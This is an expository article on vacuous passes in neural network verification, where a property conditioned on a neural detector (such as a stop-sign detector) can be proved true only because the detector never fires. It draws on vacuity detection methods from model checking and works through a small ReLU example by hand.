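# Vacuous satisfaction of properties whose antecedent is a neural detector

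## What a vacuous pass is when the condition is a neural detector

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a neural network behaves in a certain way for every input in some set, usually an infinite one, whereas testing covers only the inputs that were run. Most properties in the field have a part about the inputs and a part about the outputs, which Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls the precondition and the postcondition.

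A neural network, the controller, can drive a car by turning a camera image into a command such as "accelerate" or "decelerate". A second network, the detector, takes in the same image and fires when it recognises a stop sign. An engineer might want to prove that if the detector fires, the controller does not accelerate. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) proposed properties of this form, which use a trained network to represent a concept that nobody can define in pixels.

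Suppose the detector never fires on any image in the set being checked. Its training may have gone wrong, or every image may show an empty motorway. The property is then true whatever the controller does. If someone replaced the controller with a program that accelerates on every image, the proof would still hold.

Logicians call this vacuous truth. "Every dog in this house bites" is true of a house without dogs, and so is "no dog in this house bites". A tool can correctly prove the stop-sign property on a set of inputs where the detector never fires, but it is a mistake to read that proof as evidence about how the car behaves at stop signs.

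### The property in symbols

The region R is the set of inputs over which somebody verifies the property. It might be every possible image of a given size, or only the images within a small distance of one photograph. The detector is a network g that fires on an input x when g(x) is greater than 0. The controller is the network f whose behaviour the property constrains. With these, the property reads:

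for all x in R: if g(x) > 0, then f(x) is not "accelerate".

The "if" part, g(x) > 0, is the antecedent, and the "then" part is the consequent. A witness is a concrete input in R that makes the antecedent true, which here means an image on which the detector fires.

The "if … then" in this formula is the material conditional, which has a narrower meaning than "if … then" in ordinary speech. It is false only when the antecedent is true and the consequent is false, and it implies no causal link between them. An image on which the detector does not fire makes the antecedent false, so it satisfies the conditional whether or not the consequent is true. If the detector fires on no image in R, the property holds over all of R.

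A vacuous pass occurs when a tool proves a property but part of that property, usually the consequent, played no role in making it true. The idea comes from model checking, an older branch of verification that deals with hardware and software designs. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts that procedures for detecting vacuous passes have long been standard in that field. The definition used there, as *LASA* (2025) gives it, is slightly wider than the dog example suggests. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and some part of it does not affect the result. That can be any part, including the antecedent.

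### What a verifier looks for

Verifiers cannot go through R point by point, so they turn the property round and look for an exception. An exception has to meet three constraints at once:

- x lies in R;
- g(x) > 0;
- f(x) is "accelerate".

The property holds unless some x meets all three conditions, in which case that x is a counterexample. Most verifiers read such questions in a common language, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query in the same way, as the question of whether any input makes every assertion true. The solver either returns such an input or answers "unsatisfiable". The earlier version assumed a single network, so users had to merge a detector and a controller into one model first. The new version allows several networks in one query, and assertions can require them to share the same image.

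The field's annual competition follows the same convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a specification describes a counterexample, and proving a property means showing that nothing fits the description. A correct proof earns ten points, even if it is vacuous.

A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a counterexample. An incomplete verifier computes safe bounds on the networks' outputs over the region and returns "unknown" when the bounds are too loose to decide. If it finds that g(x) lies between −3 and −0.5 everywhere in R, the detector does not fire anywhere in R. If the bounds are −3 and 0.7, the detector may fire somewhere, or the upper bound may be too loose. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, works roughly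 this way. It first searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based method, then tries to prove the property with bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds.

The trade-off is between speed and certainty of an answer. Complete methods scale poorly to large networks, as *E-Globe* (2026) notes, because exact verification is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Bounds are quick to compute, but they produce what *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes as false alarms, apparent violations caused only by the approximation. Branch-and-bound combines the two approaches. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces, either by dividing the input set or by fixing whether a particular neuron is active, and computes new bounds on each piece.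 It stops when it has proved every piece or found a counterexample.

A proof from an incomplete tool is still reliable if the tool's bounds are safe. Some tools give weaker assurances, such as SobolBox, which Ladner and colleagues include. It samples the networks' outputs and can report "unsatisfiable" without a guarantee. If a detector fires only in a small corner of R, sampling can miss it.

None of this prevents vacuous proofs. Both complete and incomplete verifiers can return them, and they may well be among the proofs that take the least computation. In the example with the upper bound of −0.5, the tool proves the property before calculating anything about the controller.

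### Why only proofs can be vacuous

Every counterexample must satisfy all three constraints, including g(x) > 0, so it makes the detector fire and is therefore a witness. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterexample to the general property "P(x) implies Q(f(x))" as an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. Any x that meets the first of these conditions is a witness.

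An engineer therefore learns more from a counterexample than from a proof. A counterexample shows that the detector can fire in the region R and that the controller can misbehave when it does. A proof shows only that the two never happen together there, so the engineer needs a separate check, the antecedent query, to find out whether any input in R makes the detector fire.

Many verifiers treat networks as functions over the real numbers, but deployed networks run in finite-precision arithmetic, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a counterexample from the first setting may not exist in the second. The 2026 competition therefore reruns each submitted input through a fixed reference program. The input must satisfy its own constraints exactly. If the outputs violate theirs by no more than 0.0001, the result goes into a separate category, which earns full points but cannot be used to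 penalise another tool's proof. A detector's score is an output, so an alleged counterexample with g(x) = −0.00005 in the reference run could fall into that category, and it would be a witness only up to rounding. The rule holds without qualification for inputs well away from the threshold.

A witness shows only that the detector can fire somewhere in the region. It doesn't show how much of the region the detector fires on, or whether it fires on the inputs it was meant to recognise. The witness might be a patch of coloured noise that happens to push g above zero. Xie and colleagues complain that counterexamples to properties over all inputs are often unlike any real data, and the same can be true of witnesses.

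### Three reasons why a proof may carry no information

A result of "unsatisfiable" means that the three constraints have no common solution, but it does not explain why. The conflict may depend on all three, which is what the engineer hoped to establish, or a smaller group may already conflict, in which case the rest of the property had no effect on the result.

**The region is empty.** The constraints that define R can contradict each other. No input then satisfies them, so any property holds for all inputs in R. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the documentation for a smart contract prover, gives the example of a rule that requires both x > 2 and x < 1 before checking a property of a function of x. The rule always passes. Constraints that come from different people or scripts can accidentally conflict in the same way. Software verifiers have warnings for this. Dafny's *proof dependencies*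 (2023) describes one that appears whenever the Dafny language's verifier completes a proof without using the goal.

**The detector never fires in the region.** R contains plenty of inputs, but g(x) is not positive for any of them. A check for contradictory preconditions can miss this. In Xie and colleagues' formal version of the stop-sign property, the precondition only requires the two networks to receive the same image. The condition on the detector is the left half of an implication in the postcondition, so the precondition is easy to satisfy whatever the detector does.

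**The controller avoids the bad output everywhere in the region.** If f never accelerates on any input in R, the property holds whatever the detector outputs. A controller that brakes on every image passes, for example. The detector may be working correctly, but the result doesn't depend on it. Unlike the other two cases, this one establishes something about the controller that is stronger than the property required, namely that the car never accelerates in these scenes, with or without a stop sign. It doesn't show that the controller responds to stop signs.

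These explanations can overlap. A detector may never fire in a region where the controller also happens never to accelerate. Repairing the detector then produces a second proof that is no more informative than the first about how the car responds to signs. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification (2025)* draws a similar distinction for ordinary programs, between contradictory assumptions, redundant specifications and code that the proof leaves unconstrained.

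Two extra queries distinguish these cases. The antecedent query drops the constraint on the controller and searches for any x in R with g(x) > 0. Finding one shows that R is not empty and that the detector fires somewhere in it. The second query drops the constraint on the detector and searches for any x in R on which the controller accelerates. If both searches succeed and the original query is still unsatisfiable, the proof depends on both the detector and the controller.

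### Why a neural condition is hard to inspect

It is usually easy to see whether a handwritten condition can hold. If a property begins "if the speed is above 100" and the region covers speeds from 0 to 80, the condition never holds. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, has similarly readable conditions. Its networks take five measurements about two aircraft and issue advice on avoiding a collision. One property, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, covers the case in which the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In the query language, this condition becomes an interval for each measurement. The condition can be met if no interval's lower end exceeds its upper end, which takes five comparisons to check.

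Nobody can tell by reading the condition g(x) > 0 whether any image in R satisfies it. The set of images on which the detector fires depends on all of its weights together, so no individual weight shows where that set begins or whether it overlaps R. This difficulty is hard to avoid, because engineers use a detector for conditions that they cannot write by hand. To define "stop sign" as constraints on pixels, they would have to capture every position, shape and orientation that a sign can have, and Xie and colleagues remark that anybody who could do that would not need machine learning.

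Deciding whether a neural detector can ever fire is hard in general, even for small networks. SAT ReLU, one of the competition's benchmarks, consists of 100 small networks, each with a single hidden layer and between 2 and 100 inputs. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built each one from a random logical formula, so that the network's two outputs can reach a certain combination of values if and only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. He chose 50 formulas that have such an assignment and 50 that do not. If we treat that combination of outputs as a detector's firing condition, half of these detectors can never fire. With 100 inputs there are 2^100 possible assignments, about 10^30. Solvers do far better than trying them all, but a quick method for deciding whether any network's condition can be met would also quickly decide whether any logical formula can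 be satisfied, which is a famously hard problem.

It can still be easy to show that some input satisfies a particular learned condition. Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a flying robot's controller and considers only states x with c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is a trained function that roughly measures how far the system is from rest. This learned condition could also be empty, but V is zero at the resting point by definition, and it is continuous because it is built from simple piecewise linear units. If c₁ is at least zero and the search region is connected and contains the resting point, finding one state in the region with V at or above c₂ is enough to show that some state satisfies the condition. This argument doesn't work for a stop-sign detector, because no image has a guaranteed score.

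### When silence is acceptable

A vacuous pass is sometimes the correct result. Nobody has a precise definition of "all realistic road images", so, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, specifications commonly approximate this set with small regions around each image in a dataset. Many road images contain no stop sign. In the region around such an image, a good detector should not fire, so the stop-sign property should pass vacuously. The pass may reflect a useful fact, that no small disturbance of the image makes the detector report a sign that isn't there. That fact should be stated as a separate property, "for all x in R, g(x) is not positive", because the original property would also have passed if the detector had fired and the controller had responded correctly.

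Counting vacuous passes in the same total as other passes can be misleading. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, 970 of them without a stop sign, and the tool proves the property on all 1,000 regions. If the detector works as intended, at most 30 of those proofs can bear on how the controller responds to a stop sign. The total would still be 1,000 if the detector had not fired on those 30 either.

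If the detector does not fire anywhere in a region around a photograph that shows a stop sign, the vacuous pass hides the detector's failure to recognize the sign. The controller most needs checking on faded or half-hidden signs, and a detector with similar training may fail on the same ones. Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on a different dataset from the controller's to avoid such systematic errors. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, so it helps to record whether the detector should fire in each region before running the verifier.

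## How model checkers detect vacuous passes

Engineers first ran into vacuous passes in model checking, where they describe a system with a finite number of states as a graph called a Kripke structure. Each state is labeled with the atomic propositions, or simple facts, that are true in it, such as "the request line is on", and arrows lead to the states that can come next. A model checker takes the graph and a formula about how the system should behave over time, and either confirms that the system satisfies the formula or returns a run that violates it.

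### A request that never comes

The textbook case is the requirement "every request is eventually acknowledged". Writing it as a formula takes a few operators. G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". In front of these, A means "on every run the system could take from here" and E means "on at least one such run". The requirement becomes:

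AG(req ⇒ AF ack).

In words: on every run, at every step, if there is a request, then every continuation reaches an acknowledgement.

For example, a small device might have three states: *idle*, *requested* and *acknowledged*. From *idle* it can stay idle or move to *requested*. From *requested* it can only move to *acknowledged*, and from there it returns to *idle*. The proposition req is true only in *requested*, and ack is true only in *acknowledged*. The device meets the requirement because *requested* is always followed by *acknowledged*.

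Suppose the example now contains two mistakes. The engineer's description of the device's surroundings omits the arrow from *idle* to *requested*, so nobody can make a request. The device is also wired so that *requested* leads only back to itself, which means a request would wait forever.

A model checker can handle this in stages. It first marks the states from which an acknowledgement is unavoidable, which is now only *acknowledged* itself. It then finds that "req ⇒ AF ack" holds in *idle* and *acknowledged*, since neither has a request, and fails in *requested*. Finally, it looks for a run from *idle* to *requested*. There is none, because the device never leaves *idle*, so the formula passes even though the graph contains a state where it fails.

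Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, attribute this kind of pass to the environment, which controls the requests. Any device would pass in that environment, just as any controller passes when the stop-sign detector never fires.

### From antecedent failure to vacuity

Beatty and Bryant described the problem in 1994 and called it "antecedent failure": a formula of the form AG(p ⇒ q) passes because p is never true in the model. Engineers usually checked for this by hand, writing an extra formula for each property to confirm that its condition could occur. Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003), in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, call this approach "rather unsystematic" and say that, as far as they know, it still prevailed in industry. Some tools helped, such as FormalCheck, whose "sanity checks" included a search for triggering conditions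 that could never occur.

Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published a general definition of the problem and an automatic test for it in 1997, and returned to it in 2001. They reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously during the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design, a figure that later papers repeat. They wrote that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, its specification or its environment.

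The 20% figure summarizes one hardware verification group's experience on its own projects ("Our experience has shown"), without a count of designs or properties. It covers only first runs on new designs, when the design and the properties are both at their roughest. 20% seems a believable order of magnitude for that setting, but it is not an estimate of how often a neural detector stays inactive.

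The claim that vacuous passes always signal a problem is harder to defend. Armoni and colleagues cite the case studies in Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* as further support for vacuity checking, but Purandare and Somenzi write only that vacuous properties "often" signal problems. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which the people doing the verification did not consider every vacuity a problem. Similarly, a vacuous pass is the correct result for the road image without a stop sign. A vacuous pass is still a good reason to investigate, though the engineer will sometimes find nothing wrong.

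### The replacement test

Beer and colleagues define a pass as vacuous if at least one subformula does not affect the whole formula in the model being checked. A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula, such as req or AF ack. It does not affect the whole formula in a given model if the whole formula keeps the same truth value there no matter which formula replaces the subformula.

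Applying this definition directly would require trying infinitely many replacements. Beer and colleagues gave a method that avoids this, but it worked only for a restricted set of properties. Kupferman and Vardi gave a general method in papers from 1999 and 2003. For a subformula that occurs once, it is enough to replace it with the constants true and false. If both replacements give the same verdict, the subformula has no effect.

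In the device that never receives a request, replacing AF ack with true turns the formula into AG(req ⇒ true), which every system satisfies. Replacing it with false gives AG(req ⇒ false), which means that no request ever occurs, and the device satisfies that too. Both versions pass, so AF ack has no effect on the result and the pass is vacuous. Restoring the missing arrow and repairing the wiring lets the device step from *idle* to *requested*. The version with false then fails, so the pass is no longer vacuous in AF ack.

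Only the replacement by false was informative here. Making AF ack easier to satisfy can only make the whole formula easier to satisfy. Nothing is harder to satisfy than false, so if the formula passes with false in that position, it passes with anything. The replacement by true needs no run, because the formula has already passed with AF ack, which is at least as hard to satisfy as true.

The direction is reversed for req, because "req ⇒ AF ack" is the same as "either there is no request, or AF ack", which puts req under a negation. The property becomes more demanding when req is true more often, so the test replaces req with true, the most demanding choice. An occurrence has positive polarity if it is under an even number of negations and negative polarity if it is under an odd number, counting the left side of an implication as one negation. The test replaces positive occurrences with false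 and negative ones with true.

Replacing req with true gives AG AF ack, which means that acknowledgements keep occurring forever. The table compares the quiet device with two others. All three pass the original property.

| Device | AF ack replaced by false: "no request ever occurs" | req replaced by true: "acknowledgements never stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet: no requests and no acknowledgements | passes | fails |
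| On a timer: requests occur, but the device acknowledges every few steps regardless | fails | passes |
| Responsive: acknowledges after each request and may otherwise stay idle for ever | fails | fails |

Only the responsive device's pass depends on both halves of the property. The timer device is like a controller that brakes on every image. It acknowledges every request, but it would send acknowledgments even if there were no requests.

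The two extra queries from the stop-sign example are also replacement tests. The antecedent query replaces the consequent with false, which gives "the detector never fires in R". A counterexample is an input in R on which the detector fires. The query that drops the constraint on the detector replaces the antecedent with true, which gives "the controller never accelerates in R".

A vacuity report identifies the part of a property that could be replaced by anything without changing the result, but the fault may well lie elsewhere. *LASA* describes "always, if p, then eventually q" as vacuous with respect to p when p never occurs, but by the theorem it quotes from the literature, the part without effect is "eventually q". Gurfinkel and Chechik likewise name AF ack as the irrelevant part of their example. In the quiet device, the antecedent does matter, because replacing it with true makes the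 property fail, and the fault may well be that the request never comes.

The extra computation is modest. Each subformula needs at most one more run of the model checker, so the total computation is at most that of checking the original formula, multiplied by the formula's length. Some runs are redundant. For instance, replacing ack with false gives the same result as replacing AF ack with false, because something that is never true can't eventually be true.

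The test can also produce an example of a property passing. As Armoni and colleagues point out, most model checkers give a counterexample when a property fails but nothing comparable when it passes. If the property passes and its replaced version fails, however, the counterexample to the replaced version is a run of a system that behaves correctly. For the responsive device, the run goes from *idle* to *requested* and, since the original property holds, must continue to *acknowledged*. Researchers call such a run an interesting witness. An engineer can read it and judge whether the request is the kind she had in mind.

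Beer and colleagues approached the same problem with witness formulas. A property passes non-vacuously exactly when both it and its witness formula are true. For vacuity in AF ack, the witness formula is EF req, which means that some run reaches a request. This formula does not detect vacuity in req, because it is true of the timer device, where requests occur but req has no effect.

### When a subformula occurs more than once

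The polarity shortcut works only if every occurrence of the subformula has the same polarity. Armoni and colleagues found this too restrictive for ForSpec, a property language for industrial use. ForSpec has operators such as exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. Making one side easier to satisfy can make the whole formula easier or harder to satisfy, depending on the other side, so even a single occurrence has no fixed polarity.

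Vacuity can be hard to detect when a subformula appears more than once, even if the formula has no unusual operators. "Whenever p is true, p is true" holds whatever p stands for, so it should count as vacuous in p. But replacing only the left p with true gives "p is always true", which may fail, and replacing only the right p with false gives "p is never true", which may also fail. Checking one occurrence at a time can therefore miss a vacuity that is obvious when both are considered together.

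Replacing all of them together by a constant can go wrong in the other direction. Gurfinkel and Chechik use this formula:

AG(AX p ∨ AX ¬p).

It means that for every state, p has the same value in all the possible next states. Replacing both occurrences of p with true makes the left half hold, and replacing both with false makes the right half hold. Both versions pass in every system, so p has no effect according to the test with two constants. But p is the only proposition in the formula, and whether the formula is true depends on the values that p takes in the next states.

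Returning from the shortcut to the full definition, which allows any formula as a replacement, does not fix the problem. In a system with a single state that leads back to itself, every formula has one fixed truth value, so "all next states agree about p" stays true whatever formula replaces p, and the definition still counts the property as vacuous in p. Suppose an unrelated component now runs alongside, with a proposition q that may be true or false at the next step. The property still passes, because the component does not affect p. But q is now available as a replacement, and "all next states agree about q" is false, so the pass is no longer vacuous, although nothing relevant to the property has changed.

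The verdict can also change with the language. For example, the property Xq ⇒ XXq means "if q holds at the next step, it holds at the one after", and it can be checked on a run where p is true at the first step and false ever after. The run repeats the same state from the second step on, so a formula that looks only forward has the same value at each of those steps. If the language has only such formulas, every replacement for q leaves the property true, and the pass counts as vacuous. If the language also has an operator for "at the previous step", q can be replaced with "p was true at the previous step". This formula holds at the second step and fails at the third, which makes the property false, so the same pass no longer counts as vacuous.

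Armoni and colleagues responded by varying the subformula's truth value directly instead of substituting other formulas. The subformula can be set to true or false independently at each step of each run. If the property holds under every such assignment, the subformula has no effect, and the property is said to exhibit trace vacuity. In the last example, the property fails when q is set to true at the next step and false at the one after, whatever operators the language has.

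The check is simple to build because the tool only has to add a yes-or-no variable that can take either value at each step, substitute it for the subformula, and run the ordinary model checker again. The authors also examined a version in which the variable must have the same value each time a run visits a given state. They rejected it partly because it finds vacuity too easily and because deciding vacuity this way is co-NP-complete in the size of the model, which is usually far larger than the formula.

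Trace vacuity was designed for linear-time formulas, which describe one run at a time. Gurfinkel and Chechik show that it is not robust for branching-time formulas, which can compare the different ways a run might continue, as "all next states agree about p" does. In a system with one state, each step has only one successor, so the next states agree whatever values the opponent chooses, and the pass counts as vacuous. Replacing the state with two identical copies, so that a step can lead to either, produces a bisimilar system. This means that each system can match every step of the other, and every formula in the logic has the same truth value in both. But the opponent can now mark one copy true and the other false, which breaks the property, so the pass no longer counts as vacuous.

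Their remedy, bisimulation vacuity, counts a subformula as irrelevant only if the opponent fails in every system bisimilar to the given one. Bisimilar systems then always get the same verdict, and unrelated components don't affect it. In general, detecting this kind of vacuity is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, the branching-time logic in which an A or E stands directly in front of each temporal operator, and 2EXPTIME-complete for the richer CTL\*, so the worst-case time grows exponentially for CTL and doubly exponentially for CTL\*. For formulas that make claims only about all runs, never that some run exists, detecting a vacuous pass reduces to ordinary model checking.

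Ben-David and colleagues complain that some of these definitions need computationally intensive algorithms, and that the user may wait a long time for results that don't interest her. The refinements are also unnecessary for most simple properties. Gurfinkel and Chechik prove that the syntactic, structure and bisimulation definitions agree when the subformula occurs only once, or when all its occurrences have the same polarity. The request property and the stop-sign property both meet this condition, so a single well-chosen replacement gives the right answer for each part.

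### Formulas that are vacuous in every system

So far, whether a formula is vacuous has depended on the model. "Every request is eventually acknowledged" passes vacuously in the quiet device and non-vacuously in the responsive one. But some formulas are vacuous in every model where they pass. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues study these formulas for projects in which engineers write the properties before building the system from them, so there is no model to check yet.

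One example is a pair of requirements: whenever the system is busy, it eventually issues a grant, and whenever it is not busy, it eventually issues a grant. Together they require the system to keep issuing grants forever, so the busy condition is irrelevant in any system.

A less obvious formula holds if the system is not busy now and satisfies "busy until acknowledged", or if it is busy now and there is an acknowledgement now. A system that is not busy can satisfy "busy until acknowledged" only if the acknowledgement is already there. Both cases therefore require an acknowledgement now, and the formula reduces to "ack". The authors do not expect anybody to write specifications this transparent, but they say the same patterns occur in real ones, where they are harder to see.

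A formula could count as inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to a version of itself in which one subformula may take any value, or if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously, possibly because of a different subformula in each system. Fisman and colleagues prove that these definitions are equivalent, although the second looks more permissive.

If a formula passes vacuously in every system that satisfies it, then it contains one particular subformula that never matters in any of those systems. To see why, suppose instead that each subformula matters in at least one system that satisfies the formula. Placing those systems side by side gives a single system with several starting states. This combined system still satisfies the formula, and every subformula matters somewhere in it, so it does not satisfy the formula vacuously.

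The argument assumes that the system can have more than one run. If it has only one, "p or q" can pass only vacuously, because whichever of the two is true at the start makes the other unnecessary.

For linear-time formulas, this check needs memory that grows polynomially with the formula's length, which puts it in the same complexity class as deciding whether the formula can be true at all. It does not help with the stop-sign property, which is not inherently vacuous because some detectors and controllers satisfy it in a way that depends on both. Whether a given pass is vacuous depends on the detector's weights and on the region, so analyzing the formula alone cannot settle it.

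Fisman and colleagues conclude that no single definition of vacuity has proved best. Besides the ones above, they list definitions based on the model checker's proof and others limited to failures of the antecedent or the environment.

### Vacuity checks in current tools

Certora's prover for smart contracts (programs that manage funds on a blockchain) has two modes of sanity checks. The basic mode includes a vacuity check that ignores a rule's assertions and tests whether any execution can reach the end of the rule. This catches openly contradictory assumptions as well as less obvious causes of vacuity.

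In one example from the documentation, a rule calls a deposit function and then a transfer function with the same transaction data. The deposit aborts if the transaction carries no money, and the transfer aborts if it carries any. No execution gets past both calls, so the rule passes without reaching the statement it was supposed to check, even though its written assumptions don't look contradictory.

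An advanced mode adds a check on the structure of assertions. For an assertion of the form p ⇒ q, it warns if p is always false or q is always true, the two conditions in the columns of the table above. The documentation's example is "if x is below 0, then x is at least 5", where x has a numeric type that cannot be negative. The assertion passes because x is never below 0, but a user might believe she has checked whether x is at least 5 in some interesting case.

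Certora sensibly recommends starting with the basic mode, because not every rule that the advanced mode flags is wrong. But the basic mode does not warn users when an antecedent inside an assertion is never true, and the detector's condition in the stop-sign property is in that position.

Language models are a new source of vacuous properties, since they can write properties much faster than people can read them. *LASA* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write security properties for chips from the design documents, discards those it identifies as vacuous, and translates the rest into assertions for a commercial verification tool. The paper compares eleven earlier systems that apply language models to chip design and verification, and lists none as checking for vacuity.

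LASA reached about 88% coverage on average, where coverage measures how thoroughly the properties exercise a design. It also found five bugs in a deliberately flawed chip from a 2024 competition. These results are for the whole pipeline, which also retrieves documentation and rewrites its prompts when coverage is low, so they do not isolate the benefit of the vacuity check.

Automatically discarding vacuous properties makes sense when the language model has written a poor property, but it is riskier when the design is at fault. If nothing in a chip ever drives the request line, the vacuous pass may be the first sign of the fault, and discarding the property removes that sign. The IBM group's experience, even if it does not always hold, is a reason to keep such properties on a list for a person to read.

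### What carries over to neural detectors

The replacement test carries over almost unchanged, and for the stop-sign property a verifier can run it as two ordinary queries.

The difficulties with repeated subformulas mostly disappear as well, as long as the property concerns one input at a time. On a single image the detector either fires or does not, so replacing every occurrence of it with true, and then with false, covers both cases. For example, the detector has no fixed polarity in the property "the controller brakes if and only if the detector fires". Replacing the detector with true gives "the controller always brakes", and replacing it with false gives "the controller never brakes". These cannot both hold on a region that contains any inputs, so a pass always depends on the detector. The difficulties return when a requirement extends over time, because the detector can fire at one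 step and not at another.

The model checker searched the quiet device's finite state graph and found that the device could not leave *idle*. Such a search always ends, given enough time and memory. It doesn't work for a neural detector, because a region of images is continuous, or at best finite but far too large to enumerate. An incomplete verifier can return "unknown" when checking whether any image in the region satisfies the antecedent, which leaves open whether the pass is vacuous.

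The readability of atomic propositions does not carry over to neural detectors either. In the device, req is a label that an engineer attached to a state, and that label defines what counts as a request in the model. Any run that a model checker returns containing req therefore contains a request. A detector's score does not guarantee that a stop sign is present, so somebody still has to look at a witness to see whether it shows one.

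## A small detector that never fires, checked by hand

A detector with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check completely on paper. The one below is a constructed example. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the region R is the unit square. Its hidden units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
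- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- g = h₁ + h₂ − 1.2

The detector fires when g is greater than 0. The controller computes f = x₁ + 0.5 and accelerates when f is positive. Since f lies between 0.5 and 1.5 on the unit square, the controller accelerates on every input.

If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ is x₁ − x₂ and h₂ is 0; otherwise, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is x₂ − x₁. Their sum is therefore |x₁ − x₂|, which is at most 1 on the unit square. So g is at most −0.2, a value it reaches at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the detector never fires.

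A verifier will correctly prove "if the detector fires, the controller does not accelerate", even though this controller always accelerates. It will also prove the opposite, "if the detector fires, the controller accelerates". Anyone who saw both proofs would notice that something was wrong, but engineers have little reason to submit both properties.

### The replacement test on both properties

In the replacement test, the first property still holds with the consequent set to false, because the detector never fires. With the antecedent set to true instead, the property fails at easily found points such as (0.5, 0.5), where f is 1. The antecedent therefore matters, since the property holds only because the detector never fires.

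Replacing the consequent of the opposite property with false gives the same formula as before, which holds again. Replacing the antecedent with true now gives "the controller always accelerates", which also holds. Either the silent detector or the controller's fixed behavior would be enough to make the property true.

An engineer who ran only the version with the true antecedent would therefore catch the opposite property but miss the first, which is probably the one she cares about. She would catch both by running the antecedent query.

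### Answering the antecedent query

The query is whether any input in R makes g positive. The easiest way to look for such an input, called a witness, is to run the detector on labeled data, where someone has recorded whether it should fire on each input. Suppose the engineer has five labeled points, the four corners and the center. The scores are −0.2 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and −1.2 at the other three, so none of them is a witness. A single positive score would have proved that the detector can fire, but negative scores, even five million of them, prove nothing about the untested points in the square, whether the tested points are labeled or drawn at random.

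Unlike the other methods, labels can reveal that the detector is wrong on a particular input. If (1, 0) is labelled "should fire", the score of −0.2 is a mistake, whether or not the detector fires on other inputs.

A gradient search moves an input step by step in the direction that raises the score fastest. From (0.6, 0.3), where the score g is −0.9, the score rises when x₁ increases or x₂ decreases. With steps of 0.1 in each coordinate, the search passes through (0.7, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1) to (0.9, 0). There x₂ has reached the edge of the region, so only x₁ can still increase, and the search ends at (1, 0) with a score of −0.2. This is the true maximum, but the search does not prove that it is.

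If the search starts at (0.5, 0.5), both ReLUs receive 0. Software usually takes the slope of ReLU at that point to be 0, so the search computes a gradient of zero and stops where it began. It would stop there even if the threshold were 0.8 instead of 1.2, although the detector would then fire at (1, 0). Restarting from several points makes such failures less likely, but failing to find an input that fires the detector still doesn't prove that none exists. Li and Li (2025) make the same point in *MUC-G4* about the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. If a search does find an input that fires the detector, anyone can confirm the result without trusting the search, by running the input through the detector and reading off the score.

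To prove that the detector never fires, a verifier needs an upper bound on g over the whole region. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so interval bounds put h₁ and h₂ each between 0 and 1, and g between −1.2 and 0.8. The upper bound is positive, so the result is inconclusive. Reaching 0.8 would require both hidden units to equal 1, but then x₁ − x₂ would have to equal 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval bounds include this impossible case because they bound each unit separately.

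Cutting the region into pieces can tighten the bound enough to prove that the detector never fires. Cutting the square in half is not enough, because in the half where x₁ is at most 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so the bound on g is still positive, at 0.3. If we cut the square into quarters, each hidden unit is at most 0.5 in the quarter where both inputs are at most 0.5 and in the one where both are at least 0.5. In the other two quarters, one unit is at most 1 and the other is always 0. The bound on g is therefore −0.2 in all four quarters, which proves that the detector never fires. But halving the range of every pixel in a 1,000-pixel image would produce 2^1000 pieces, so a verifier has to be selective about where it cuts.

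Linear relaxation gets the same bound without cutting anything. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Write z for x₁ − x₂. Between z = −1 and z = 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line that joins its two endpoints, which gives

h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 and, by symmetry, h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2.

When the verifier adds these two bounds, z cancels and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, so g is at most −0.2, which also proves that the detector never fires. The lines succeed where the intervals failed because both lines still depend on z, so one bound falls as the other rises.

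Bounds like these are not always tight enough to prove that a detector never fires. Take k = h₁ − 2h₃ − 0.7, with h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5). The value of h₁ − 2h₃ rises to 0.5 as z goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at z = 1. So k is also at most −0.2 and never fires. To bound k from above, the verifier needs an upper bound on h₁ and a lower bound on h₃, because h₃ enters with a minus sign. Using h₃ ≥ 0 gives k ≤ 0.3. Using h₃ ≥ z − 0.5 as well lowers the bound to 0.05, which is much closer but still positive. A positive upper bound therefore does not show that a detector can fire.

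An exact case split settles the matter for both detectors. For g there are two cases:

- If z is at least 0, then h₁ = z and h₂ = 0, so g = z − 1.2, which is at most −0.2.
- If z is at most 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −z, so g = −z − 1.2, which is again at most −0.2.

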